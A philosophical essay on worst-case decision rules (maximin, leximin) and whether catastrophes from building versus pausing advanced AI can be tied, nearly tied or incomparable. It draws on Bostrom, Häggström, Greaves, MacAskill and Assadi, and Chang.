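# When two worst-case catastrophes count as tied: near-ties, vagueness and incomparability in the choice between building and pausing advanced AI

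## When does a worst-case rule need to break a tie?

A worst-case decision rule compares options by their worst possible outcomes. The best known, maximin, selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Economists and philosophers have studied such rules mainly for situations in which nobody can say how probable the outcomes are, and the development of very capable artificial intelligence seems to some people to be such a situation. But continuing that development and halting it could perhaps both end in catastrophe, and the two worst outcomes may then be equally bad, nearly so, or hard to rank at all. Maximin gives no guidance when the worst outcomes tie. Leximin, an extension of maximin, then compares the second-worst outcomes, which may favour one of the options.

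Here, building means continuing to develop more capable AI systems, and pausing means halting or delaying that development for a time. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill in the US Congress from Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has set rules for it. By 2 December the bill had not moved since going to a Senate committee, as Gioino reported in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (2026).

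### Choosing without probabilities

Most decision theory starts from probabilities. A chooser multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and takes the one with the highest total. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) lists this method and maximin among the three most prominent criteria for choice under uncertainty, but restricts this method to cases where the chooser finds some probability distribution credible.

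Sometimes no probability distribution over the outcomes is credible. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) uses "Knightian uncertainty" for cases in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them, and suggests that artificial intelligence may be such a case. This can happen because the event has no precedent, or because it depends on parts of a system whose interactions nobody can predict. Sunstein objects that assuming all the outcomes are equally likely is as arbitrary as any other assumption, since the chooser in these cases has no reason to believe it.

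Maximin ignores probabilities. Sunstein borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a gunshot wound, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. The gunshot wound is worse than the slap, so someone following maximin chooses B. Someone who knew that A would almost certainly bring the $100 and B the slap might sensibly choose A, but the chooser in the example doesn't know how likely each outcome is.

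John Rawls, who made maximin central to a theory of justice, thought the rule plausible only in situations with three features, which Sunstein sets out. First, the chooser cannot estimate the probabilities, or can do so only very insecurely. Second, the chooser cares little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees. Third, the rejected options have outcomes that a person could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threats must be credible, so "worst case" here means the worst outcome among those under consideration, not the worst that anyone can imagine.

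The choice between building and pausing fits this list less well than it may seem to. Gardiner's example is persuasive because B guarantees a tolerable minimum, a slap rather than a gunshot. If both building and pausing could end in catastrophe, the minimum that maximin guarantees is itself a catastrophe, and nearly everyone would care a good deal about doing better than that. Sunstein raises a related difficulty for precaution in general, that steps to eliminate one worst case may create uncertain risks of their own. These are reasons to doubt that maximin is the right rule for this choice. They are weaker reasons against a more modest position, on which the worst case comes first but the other outcomes still count for something.

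*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) separates two grounds for attending to worst outcomes. The first is that a person who lacks sharp probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is aversion to risk, which can lead a person to give more weight to worse scenarios even when the probabilities are known. The paper defends the second ground as the better basis for precaution. Either ground can support a rule that gives the worst case extra weight but not all the weight. Such a rule counts the second-worst outcomes from the start, so it matters little whether the worst cases tie. Ties become important only for someone who ignores all other outcomes unless the worst cases tie.

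### From maximin to leximin

The economist Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, gives both rules an exact form. A decision assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and a function $u$ gives each outcome a number, higher for better. Maximin then selects a decision $d^*$ if, for every available decision $d$,

$$\min_s u(d^*(s)) \ge \min_s u(d(s)).$$

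Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes. When two options have equally bad worst outcomes, it permits either, whatever their other outcomes.

When the worst outcomes of two options tie, maximin permits either one, even if one is otherwise inferior. Suppose that one option yields −100, −20 or +50, depending on the state of the world, and that another yields −100, −20 or +40 in the same three states. The second option is never better and is worse in one state, yet maximin permits it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* notes that decision theorists agree that a choice should respect this kind of dominance.

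Leximin removes the defect. It ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter counts only for words that share a first letter. We first compare the options' worst outcomes and choose the option whose worst outcome is less bad. If they are equally bad, we compare the second-worst outcomes, and so on until we find a difference. In the case just given, the options first differ in their third-worst outcomes, where +50 beats +40.

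Leximin compares the second-worst outcomes only when the worst outcomes are exactly tied, meaning that any improvement to one of them, however small, would make it the less bad. In Maskin's definition, a rival defeats an option if some outcome of the rival is better than its counterpart and every outcome of the rival below that one is exactly as good as its counterpart. "Exactly as good" means indifference, the relation between two outcomes with the same number.

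Leximin has support beyond its repair of one defect. Maskin proved that, given enough distinct levels of good and bad, only two rules meet a short list of requirements. The chooser's selections must be consistent as options are added or removed, and must respect dominance. Relabelling the states or options must not matter, nor must adding states in which all the options turn out alike. Only the order of the outcomes may count. The two rules are leximin and its optimistic counterpart, which compares the best outcomes first. A requirement of weak pessimism, roughly that the chooser does not always act as if the best will happen, rules out the counterpart.

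### A one-point difference

Suppose Build has three possible outcomes, −100, −20 and +50, and Pause has −99, −60 and +50. These numbers are stipulated to show the structure of the choice and are not estimates of how dangerous either course is.

The worst case of Pause is −99 and the worst case of Build is −100, so Pause wins under leximin. The second-worst outcomes don't affect the choice, even though Build's is forty points better (−20 against −60). If the worst case of Pause were one point lower, the worst cases would tie at −100, the second-worst outcomes would decide, and Build would win.

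Nothing here depends on which option bears which name. Swap the labels and the same one-point difference favours Build, while the tie favours Pause.

| Version | Build | Pause | Choice under leximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −100, −20, +50 | −99, −60, +50 | Pause |
| Original, worst cases tied | −100, −20, +50 | −100, −60, +50 | Build |
| Mirror image | −99, −60, +50 | −100, −20, +50 | Build |
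| Mirror image, worst cases tied | −100, −60, +50 | −100, −20, +50 | Pause |

A smaller difference would have the same effect. Pause still wins if its worst case is −99.999, and Build wins if it is −100.001, because the worst cases differ. The second-worst outcomes decide only when Pause's worst case is exactly −100. If badness varies continuously, two catastrophes with different causes would be exactly equally bad only by coincidence, and leximin would nearly always agree with maximin. Its tie-breaker would then seldom be needed, unless both options could lead to the very same outcome or something looser than an exact tie is enough.

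Other rules select Build in the original example. If the three outcomes of each option are treated as equally likely, Build averages about −23 and Pause about −36. Minimax regret, the third prominent criterion, compares options by their largest shortfall from the best available outcome in each state. If the outcomes of the two options occur in the same three states in the order listed, Build falls short by at most one point and Pause by as much as forty, so this rule also selects Build. Selecting Pause in this example therefore requires a rule that gives the worst case absolute priority, even though the two worst cases differ by only one point.

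Breaking ties by the second-worst outcome has its own drawback, which is that the choice can depend on how finely the states of the world are described. Suppose the two disasters in the second row of the table occur in different states. Build ends at −100 in the first state, −20 in the second and +50 in the third, while Pause ends at −60, −100 and +50. Leximin selects Build, as before. If we split the first state into two that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the outcome, Build's list, from worst to best, becomes −100, −100, −20, +50, and Pause's becomes −100, −60, −60, +50. Leximin now selects Pause because its second-worst outcome is better, although nothing in the world has changed. Maximin avoids this problem because repeating an outcome cannot change the minimum. Maskin regards indifference to such repetition as the property that best captures complete ignorance, so someone drawn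 to worst-case rules because probabilities are missing has some reason to be uneasy about leximin. The problem arises only when the worst outcomes tie. If Pause's worst outcome is the original −99 instead of −100, Pause wins under either description.

### What the numbers take for granted

Leximin uses only the order of the outcomes, so the one-point gap between −100 and −99 has no size under the rule. Maskin's treatment allows any rescaling that keeps better outcomes above worse ones, so one could replace −100 with −1,000,000, leave every other number alone, and get the same choice. Anyone who objects that Pause wins by too little is using a further scale, one that measures the gap between two catastrophes, and needs to explain where that scale comes from.

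When we put numbers on the outcomes of building and pausing, we also assume that badness orders them completely, so that for any pair, either one outcome is worse or the two are exactly as bad. We assume too that the order is precise, with each outcome at a definite place in it. Maskin starts from an ordering of this kind, and the assumption is harmless for sums of money. It is far less obviously true of two catastrophes that differ in who suffers, for how long, and what would be lost.

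Someone who calls two such catastrophes "about equally bad" may be describing an exact tie or one of several other situations. In a near-tie, one outcome is worse, but only by a little relative to some stated scale. A person might then want a tolerance band, which is a margin within which differences count as ties, or a threshold that puts both outcomes in a single class of catastrophes. Two outcomes are unranked when neither is worse and they are not exactly tied, so no pair of numbers represents them correctly. The comparison may instead be vague, with no determinate answer to which outcome is worse, just as there may be none to whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Or the answer may be definite but unknown, because nobody has the evidence to tell whether the true figures are −100 and −99 or the reverse.

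## Are the worst outcomes of building and pausing AI equally bad?

The scores of −100 and −99 in the running example stand for catastrophes that someone would have to describe before comparing them. The result depends on what makes an outcome bad. Someone who counts only the years of life that people now living would lose may judge one disaster worse than the other, while someone who also counts the generations that would never exist may judge the two almost equally bad. Giving great weight to suffering can change the result again.

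### Candidates for the worst case

Critics of building most often have human extinction in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, according to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), superintelligent AI would mean almost certain doom and nations should ban it worldwide. In September 2026, a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026).

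Other warnings concern a loss of control that people might survive. The AI researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" very soon, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues on a slower version, in which several social systems could each drift away from human influence. A future full of suffering is perhaps worse than either. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosophers MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine the resources of the whole solar system supporting a huge number of beings in excruciating pain.

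Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Three of them could end in catastrophe on the same scale as the worst outcomes of building AI. Development might continue in secret or in less cooperative states, under less scrupulous people. The system that enforces the pause might push the world towards totalitarian rule. And the world would stay exposed for longer to dangers that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce, some of which might kill everyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), since updated, reports that in March 2026 users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three points and everything else about two. A worst-case rule doesn't use the size of these figures, but they are some evidence that extinction from another cause is credible enough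 to count among the possible outcomes.

The two lists overlap. Building AI could also lead to authoritarian rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, with rapid AI progress, two of the eight largest democracies would turn authoritarian by 2040. And a pause that reckless developers evade could end in the disaster it was meant to prevent. Even so, the worst outcomes of building and pausing may not be exactly tied under maximin, because two outcomes can both be called "extinction" and still differ in when it happens and in what, if anything, exists afterwards. Whether such differences matter depends on the standard of value.

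### "If nobody builds it, everyone dies"

Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that one could just as well say that if nobody builds superintelligence, everyone dies. About 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

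The paper uses a person-affecting standard, meaning here that only the interests of people who already exist count. On average those people have about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age a little over 30. Suppose that superintelligence, if it goes well, leads to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Average remaining life would then be about 1/0.0007, or 1,400 years. Let $x$ be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching immediately gives people more expected years than never launching if

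$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{that is,}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

The general version allows for life after a successful launch to be better as well as longer. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after, and $q_0$ and $q_1$ the quality of life, the ceiling is

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}.$$

The ceiling depends heavily on how much life superintelligence adds. If it raised the average from 40 years to only 60, with no gain in quality, the same formula would give a ceiling of about 33%.

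None of this shows that the worst cases tie, because the calculation weighs outcomes by their probabilities, which maximin ignores. Someone applying maximin to the same model would compare immediate death with about 40 more years of life, and would decline to launch for any $x$ above zero. The slogan also compares the worst outcome of building with the ordinary outcome of not building, which is the death in old age that most people already expect. The worst case of a pause would be one of the disasters on Bostrom's list, some of which could leave people with far fewer than 40 years.

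A pause need not last forever, and most of the paper concerns how long to wait. In one model the probability of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$ as safety research advances, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. The delay that maximises expected years of life is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or zero if this comes out negative. Say that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. With an initial risk of 20%, the best delay is about eight months. With an initial risk of 50% it is a little over nine years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%.

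Under maximin, that fall does not count in favor of the nine-year pause. The launch at the end can still kill everyone, so the worst case of pausing is the worst case of building, nine years later. This is awkward for anyone defending a pause on worst-case grounds, because the main benefit people claim for a temporary pause is a lower chance of disaster. On Bostrom's standard, however, the extra years make the later disaster less bad, so even here the two outcomes are not exactly tied.

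### How near is a near-tie?

In the simple model, the two bad outcomes are immediate death and an ordinary remaining life, and the gap between them is 40 years per person, or 320 billion years of life across about eight billion people. That gap is all the life each person has left, but it is less than 3% of the 1,400 years that a successful launch would bring. Whether the two outcomes are nearly tied therefore depends on what the gap is compared with.

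Even with 1,400 years as the yardstick, the size of the gap depends on how those years are valued, and Bostrom adjusts their value in two ways. The first allows for diminishing returns, so that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already has centuries. With the curvature Bostrom takes from health economics, the value of a life grows roughly as its length to the power 0.74. The second discounts future years, in the main case by 3% a year. At that rate, an average of 40 remaining years is worth about 18 years enjoyed now, and an average of 1,400 is worth only about 33. Applied separately to the simple model, the two adjustments give gaps of very different sizes.

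| What the 40-year gap is compared with | Size of the gap on that scale |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 3% |
| 1,400 years, with diminishing returns | 7% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 56% |
| 60 years | 67% |
| 40 years | 100% |

The first and fourth rows differ only in how good the *best* outcome is, which raises a problem for worst-case reasoning. If scientists found that no medicine could extend people's lives much beyond their present lifespan, immediate death and 40 more years of life would no longer look nearly tied, although neither outcome would have changed. Maximin ignores the best outcomes, but this way of judging the worst cases nearly equal depends on how good the best outcome is.

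One could avoid this by choosing a scale that doesn't depend on what superintelligence might achieve, such as the length of an ordinary life. The gap between the worst cases is enormous on that scale. Bostrom's argument is based on expected years, so it doesn't require the near-tie. Anyone who concludes that the worst cases cancel out because "everyone dies either way" does rely on the near-tie, and would have to defend the longer scale.

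### Häggström's objection

In *Full speed ahead!*, a 2026 response to Bostrom, the mathematician Olle Häggström rejects the standard itself. He objects that the analysis counts only people alive today, and that it considers their well-being but mostly leaves out what they want. Many people want humanity to continue, which gives them reason to think a disaster that kills everyone at once is much worse than the same number of ordinary deaths spread over decades, after which children and grandchildren carry on. Bostrom's calculation compares these outcomes only by the years of life lost.

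Bostrom does discuss people's concern for one another. An old person may prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may prefer an earlier one for a parent's sake, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. As Häggström points out, this still counts only people who are alive now.

Häggström also complains that the paper never mentions consent, and would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In an earlier paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Häggström grants that giving each person a veto would in effect ban any project that affects many people, and asks for democratic consent instead. This part of the objection is about who may take the risk, so it would stand even if the two worst cases were exactly tied.

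People can weigh these outcomes very differently. The same paper discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept an extinction risk from AI of up to 2%, partly because advanced AI might save humanity from other threats. On Bostrom's numbers, each person loses 40 years if a launch fails and gains 1,360 if it succeeds, so the gain is 34 times the loss. Leaving other threats aside, someone who arrived at a 2% ceiling by weighing expected gains against expected losses would have to think the loss 49 times as large as the gain. Someone who thinks that is unlikely to regard extinction and ordinary mortality as nearly equally bad.

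Häggström expects Bostrom to reply that the paper only works out what follows from one standard, and calls such a reply a way of escaping responsibility for what one chooses to publish first. Bostrom does describe the paper that way. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* states that its analysis does not by itself support particular policies. In a preface to the online version, Bostrom explains that the original plan included an analysis from an impersonal perspective, which "might never get done", and stresses that other important factors would bear on which timeline is best overall. This seems a fair reply to anyone who accuses Bostrom of mistaking one standard for the whole of ethics, but it gives someone who does not share that standard no reason to accept the 3% figure.

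### Counting the people who might never exist

An impersonal standard also counts people whose existence depends on what we do now. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks which events would be the largest catastrophes by such a standard, and concludes that they include more than extinction. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population that lives at subsistence level and never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support.

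Greaves considers these about as bad as extinction because each massively reduces the total welfare of everyone who will ever live. Either far fewer people live or their lives go far worse, for as long as humanity lasts. On this view, an existential catastrophe is any event roughly as bad as premature human extinction, or worse.

The benchmark works only if extinction is enormously bad. That follows naturally from totalism, the view that the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare in all the lives it ever contains. It is less clear on person-affecting views, and on views that give strong priority to reducing suffering, extinction may not be bad at all. People who hold such views would probably not consider the two outcomes similarly bad, since, as Greaves notes, they will probably still regard a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe of the relevant kind.

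Even for a totalist, "similarly bad" outcomes are only nearly tied, and the difference between them can be a vast number of lives. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by Bostrom of $10^{16}$ future people on Earth. Suppose a war leaves survivors who have only $10^{14}$ descendants over all time, each as well off as people would otherwise have been. Humanity has then lost 99% of its future, which is within one percentage point of extinction. But the remaining 1% is 100 trillion lives, more than twelve thousand times the number of people alive today. Under leximin, this is not a tie, and it is hard to see why a person should ignore 100 trillion lives because a larger number was once possible.

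Timing, on the other hand, hardly matters to a totalist, who measures by the lost future. If a pause holds and an engineered virus kills everyone after people have lived another 40 years on average, there are 320 billion more years of life than if AI kills everyone now. That difference is all that matters to someone who measures by an ordinary life, but it is less than a millionth of what $10^{16}$ ordinary lifetimes would contain.

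What comes after the extinction may matter far more. Greaves points out that an AI takeover that wiped out humanity need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created large numbers of beings with very good lives. A virus that left no successors would offer no such possibility. But the AI might instead leave its territory without anything of value, or fill it with suffering. Under an impersonal standard, extinction through building and extinction during a pause could therefore be nearly tied or very far apart, depending on facts about the successors that nobody now knows.

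### Do bad futures form a single group?

The idea that all catastrophes are about equally bad has a more general form, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy. On this view, possible futures fall into two clusters, one with value near zero and one with very high value. There is little probability in between, and nothing we do can move outcomes outside the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi argue that Dichotomy underlies Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

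Getting from Dichotomy to Maxipok also requires assuming that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption fairly innocuous and do not contest it. If it holds for building and pausing, any two catastrophes in the low cluster are near-tied, though not necessarily exactly tied, because the difference between them is very small compared with their distance from a very good future.

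MacAskill and Assadi contest Dichotomy. A dictator with a permanent worldwide regime could use it to do as much good as possible, as much harm as possible, or anything between, and they see no reason why the results should cluster. Different groups may also divide up the resources of the future. If some use their share well and others waste it, the total value could fall anywhere between nothing and the best achievable. Their other general argument is that we should be uncertain whether Dichotomy is true, and averaging a two-cluster distribution with a spread-out one gives a spread-out result. They admit that this is too quick, since the clusters could still dominate if the best futures were far better given Dichotomy, but they find no good reason to think so.

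Their main example resembles one of the dangers of pausing. Governments could form a strong world state that cuts this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian controls would permanently lower the value of the future by 5%. If a future without catastrophe has a value of 100 and extinction has a value of 0, the expected value is 99 without the world state, and the value is certain to be 95 with it. Removing the extinction risk adds one point, but the permanent loss of freedom takes away five. Someone who sorted futures only into catastrophes and non-catastrophes would choose the world state and overlook the larger loss.

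### Suffering and the bottom of the scale

Futures with great suffering create a different problem for the supposed tie, because they are worse than extinction. If an empty future has a value of about zero, a future in which enormous numbers of beings live in agony has a value far below zero. Greaves's benchmark includes the phrase "or worse", which puts such futures in the same class as extinction but doesn't make them equally bad.

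MacAskill and Assadi argue that there is no limit to how bad outcomes of this kind can be. They imagine a solar system full of suffering. Suppose someone could gamble on a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly or make that future ten times larger. If ten times as many sufferers is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only when the chance of the larger future is below one in ten. They find this plausible, and think that making any such future much bigger could make it twice as bad. If so, there is in principle no worst outcome to which maximin could be applied. In practice, the resources within reach are finite, and the worst case would be a future in which someone used all of them to produce suffering.

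The distance from extinction to a good future may not be the right scale for judging near-ties. MacAskill and Assadi consider a view on which goodness has an upper limit but badness does not, and on which a pleasant civilisation in one solar system is already close to the limit. Because about $10^{22}$ star systems are within reach, on that view the distance from zero down to the worst feasible future would be more than $10^{22}$ times the distance from zero up to the best one. Two terrible futures that differed by a tiny fraction of that range could then be further apart than extinction and utopia.

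Building arguably has the worse outcome by this standard. MacAskill and Assadi think that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, could let a regime last indefinitely, because digital enforcers can copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and check that their goals have not changed. A tyranny without such machines would have to rely on people, who die and change their minds. But this argument supports only a pause that lasts. If the pause ends, or somebody evades it, the same machines may arrive in a world whose government has already become more authoritarian to enforce the pause. The worst credible outcome of a temporary pause could therefore be as bad as that of building, or worse.

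### One survey question for two catastrophes

Surveys of experts mostly don't make this comparison. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Among other questions, they asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (as reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

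Those answers date from 2023. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* said in October 2025 that the results were still to come. For the 2026 paper, the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the question. Their mean answer before the event was 50.5%, though people who choose to attend such an event are hardly typical. In a newer survey, more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). That survey result is about policy, and people who favour a slowdown can fear quite different outcomes.

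Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the researchers' survey framed its question. The words "or similarly" make it hard to compare worst cases because they combine two outcomes in a single probability, so a reply of 5% doesn't show how much of that is extinction. Later accounts can lose the distinction altogether. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that "doom" may mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, yet its own list of individual estimates mixes them. It gives a range of 10–25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which matches a remark that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes in full. In that remark, Amodei was speaking of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization", which could include extinction but also much else.

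Grouping the two outcomes together makes good sense on an impersonal standard. MacAskill and Assadi describe a misaligned AI that creates a future of almost no value but conserves human beings, much as people conserve giant pandas, and they count this outcome as an existential catastrophe. On Bostrom's person-affecting standard, the same outcome could be far better than extinction because people alive today might survive, and Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. Two researchers can both put the combined probability at 5% even if one would much prefer the panda's life to death and the other would much prefer death.

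## Can a small improvement show that two catastrophes are neither ranked nor equal?

Suppose someone compares human extinction with permanent totalitarian rule and, after long thought, finds neither worse. The small-improvement argument is a reason to hesitate before giving both the same score, say −100, and letting leximin move on to the second-worst outcomes. If two catastrophes are equally bad, making one of them slightly less bad should make it the lesser evil, but for some pairs it seems not to.

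### How the argument works

*The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) gives the argument a general form. "Better" always means better in some stated respect, and for catastrophes it means less bad.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is slightly better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either, and none of the three ordinary relations (better, worse, equally good) holds between them.

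The conclusion depends on a principle that often goes unstated: whatever is better than one of two equals is better than the other. With $\succ$ for "better than" and $\sim$ for "equally good",

$$(x \succ y \ \text{ and } \ y \sim z) \ \Rightarrow\ x \succ z.$$

If A and B were equal, A+ would be better than B, because it is better than A. But A+ is not better than B, so A and B are not equal.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Leonard Savage hinted at a version of the argument about preferences in 1954, and Duncan Luce presented another in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa. Ronald de Sousa brought the argument into philosophy in 1974. Raleigh's *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* quotes de Sousa's example, in which a woman seems indifferent between keeping her virtue and having $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she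 were indifferent, she ought to prefer $1,500 to her virtue. She doesn't, and de Sousa concluded that virtue and the money were incomparable for her.

The best-known case comes from Joseph Raz's 1986 book *The Morality of Freedom*. A person could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be.

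### Extinction against permanent tyranny

A catastrophe version compares two outcomes that are bad in different ways. In one, everyone dies painlessly ten years from now and nothing of value follows. In the other, a regime that nobody can ever remove takes control of the world. People live on for as long as they otherwise would have, in modest comfort, but without political freedom and in fear of the police. Suppose neither outcome seems worse. Now suppose extinction comes three years later, and those three extra years are good. This is plainly less bad than extinction after ten years, but it is much less clear that it is less bad than endless tyranny. The comparison was hard because it weighed the end of humanity against the permanent loss of its freedom, and three more good years hardly seem to affect that.

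By contrast, a small improvement can break a tie between two extinctions. Suppose a virus kills everyone painlessly ten years from now, and in another outcome a different virus does the same on the same day. Neither outcome is worse. If people get three more good years before one of the viruses strikes, that outcome is less bad than the other, because the two now differ only in date and nothing else prevents us from ranking them.

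The running example cannot represent extinction and tyranny if these judgments are right. Suppose extinction in ten years scores −100 and extinction in thirteen years scores −99. Tyranny is neither worse nor less bad than the earlier extinction, so it must also score −100, because any other score would rank the two. But then the later extinction would be less bad than tyranny, which contradicts the judgments.

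A totalist should not accept these judgments. On that view, each outcome has a total amount of welfare, and three more good years for eight billion people add 24 billion years of life to one of the totals. The totalist may not know which total is higher, but either one is higher or they are equal. The judgment that neither catastrophe is worse, and that three years would not change this, is more natural for someone who thinks that deaths, freedom, suffering and the survival of human culture all matter and who has no formula for trading them off. Chang allows for standards like this, holding that every comparison must be made in some respect but that the respect can be just a list of the things that matter.

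But two outcomes can be ranked without a formula. As Chang (2013) points out in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, two items can lack a common unit of measurement and still have an order, like the entries in a list of priorities. Someone might be sure that a regime which tortures everyone is worse than painless extinction without knowing how many times worse. Leximin could handle that pair because it needs only an order.

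### Incomparable, or on a par?

Even if the argument succeeds for extinction and tyranny, philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Raz holds that no comparison holds between them. His test, quoted in Messerli and Reuter's *Hard cases of comparison* (2016), is a "failure of transitivity". In this case, extinction in ten years is neither better nor worse than tyranny, and tyranny is neither better nor worse than extinction in thirteen years. If "neither better nor worse" meant "equally good", the two extinctions would also be equally good, but the later one is better.

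Chang thinks that Raz's conclusion comes too quickly, because it follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can be comparable. Someone who recognised only "better" and "worse" would call two equally good things incomparable because they had overlooked a relation, and Raz might have overlooked one too. Chang counts two items as comparable if some positive relation holds between them, meaning one that describes how they are related, such as "better than", and not merely how they are not, such as "not worse than". Parity is Chang's name for a fourth positive relation, which can hold when the other three fail.

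The case for this relation is the chaining argument. Suppose that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other and that they are not equally creative. Imagine a long series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly worse than the one before in a single respect and otherwise the same. The series ends with a very bad sculptor whom Chang calls Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang relies on the intuition that a small change in a single respect cannot make two comparable but very different items incomparable. Mozart is therefore also comparable with the sculptor just before Talentlessi, and by the same step with each earlier sculptor, back to Michelangelo. Since neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative and they are not equally creative, some fourth relation must hold between them.

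One can build the same kind of chain for catastrophes. Most people would probably agree that extinction after a million good years is less bad than a tyranny that begins soon and never ends. We can then remove the good years one at a time. If losing a single year cannot make the two outcomes incomparable, then extinction in ten years is also comparable with the tyranny, and the two are on a par.

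Chang places two limits on the argument that make this chain weaker than the one about sculptors. The intuition about small changes holds only where the things that matter can be balanced against one another. In Chang's counterexample, nobody can weigh one person's well-being against another's, so one state of affairs is better than another only if it is better for someone and worse for no one. A state in which you have 10 units of well-being and your neighbour has 9 is then incomparable with one in which you have 9 and your neighbour has 10. Raising your 9 to 10 in the second state makes it better than the first, so a single unit is enough to turn incomparability into comparability. Someone who thinks that freedom and survival cannot be balanced against each other either can reject the chain.

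The other limit concerns changes that bring in a new kind of value. In Chang's example, small raises that take a lawyer's salary from $82,000 to $515,600 eventually put the lawyer in the upper class, which is more than just having more money. A million good years would surely bring arts, sciences and ways of living that ten years could not, so it isn't obvious that the chain from a million years down to ten varies in only one respect. Chang needs only one chain that does so to show that parity is possible, but anyone who says that extinction and tyranny are on a par needs it to be true of this chain.

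A more basic complaint is that the chaining argument resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet removing enough grains does. Philosophers call this kind of argument a sorites. Luke Elson, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the chaining argument's critics, objects that it is a sorites. Chang admits that it has that form, but so do some sound arguments, such as the proof that we reach only natural numbers by starting at 0 and repeatedly adding 1. Comparability also seems to be all or nothing, whereas baldness, another standard sorites example, comes in degrees. Chang is not certain that this difference is decisive.

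We have reason to distrust the chain even if it is not a sorites. On Chang's own view, extinction after a million good years is better than tyranny, and extinction after ten is not. If the chain has sharp boundaries, losing one particular year turns "better" into "on a par". Once we accept that, it is harder to insist that losing a single year could not turn "better" into "incomparable". Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, finds the most controversial step at the same place. Someone who recognises only three relations will refuse to go beyond the last item that is still better or worse, although the later steps are less troublesome. Chang can answer that becoming incomparable is a far bigger change than passing from better to on a par, because incomparable items have no difference in value, not even a difference of zero. That answer will appeal mainly to people who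 already share Chang's view of comparability.

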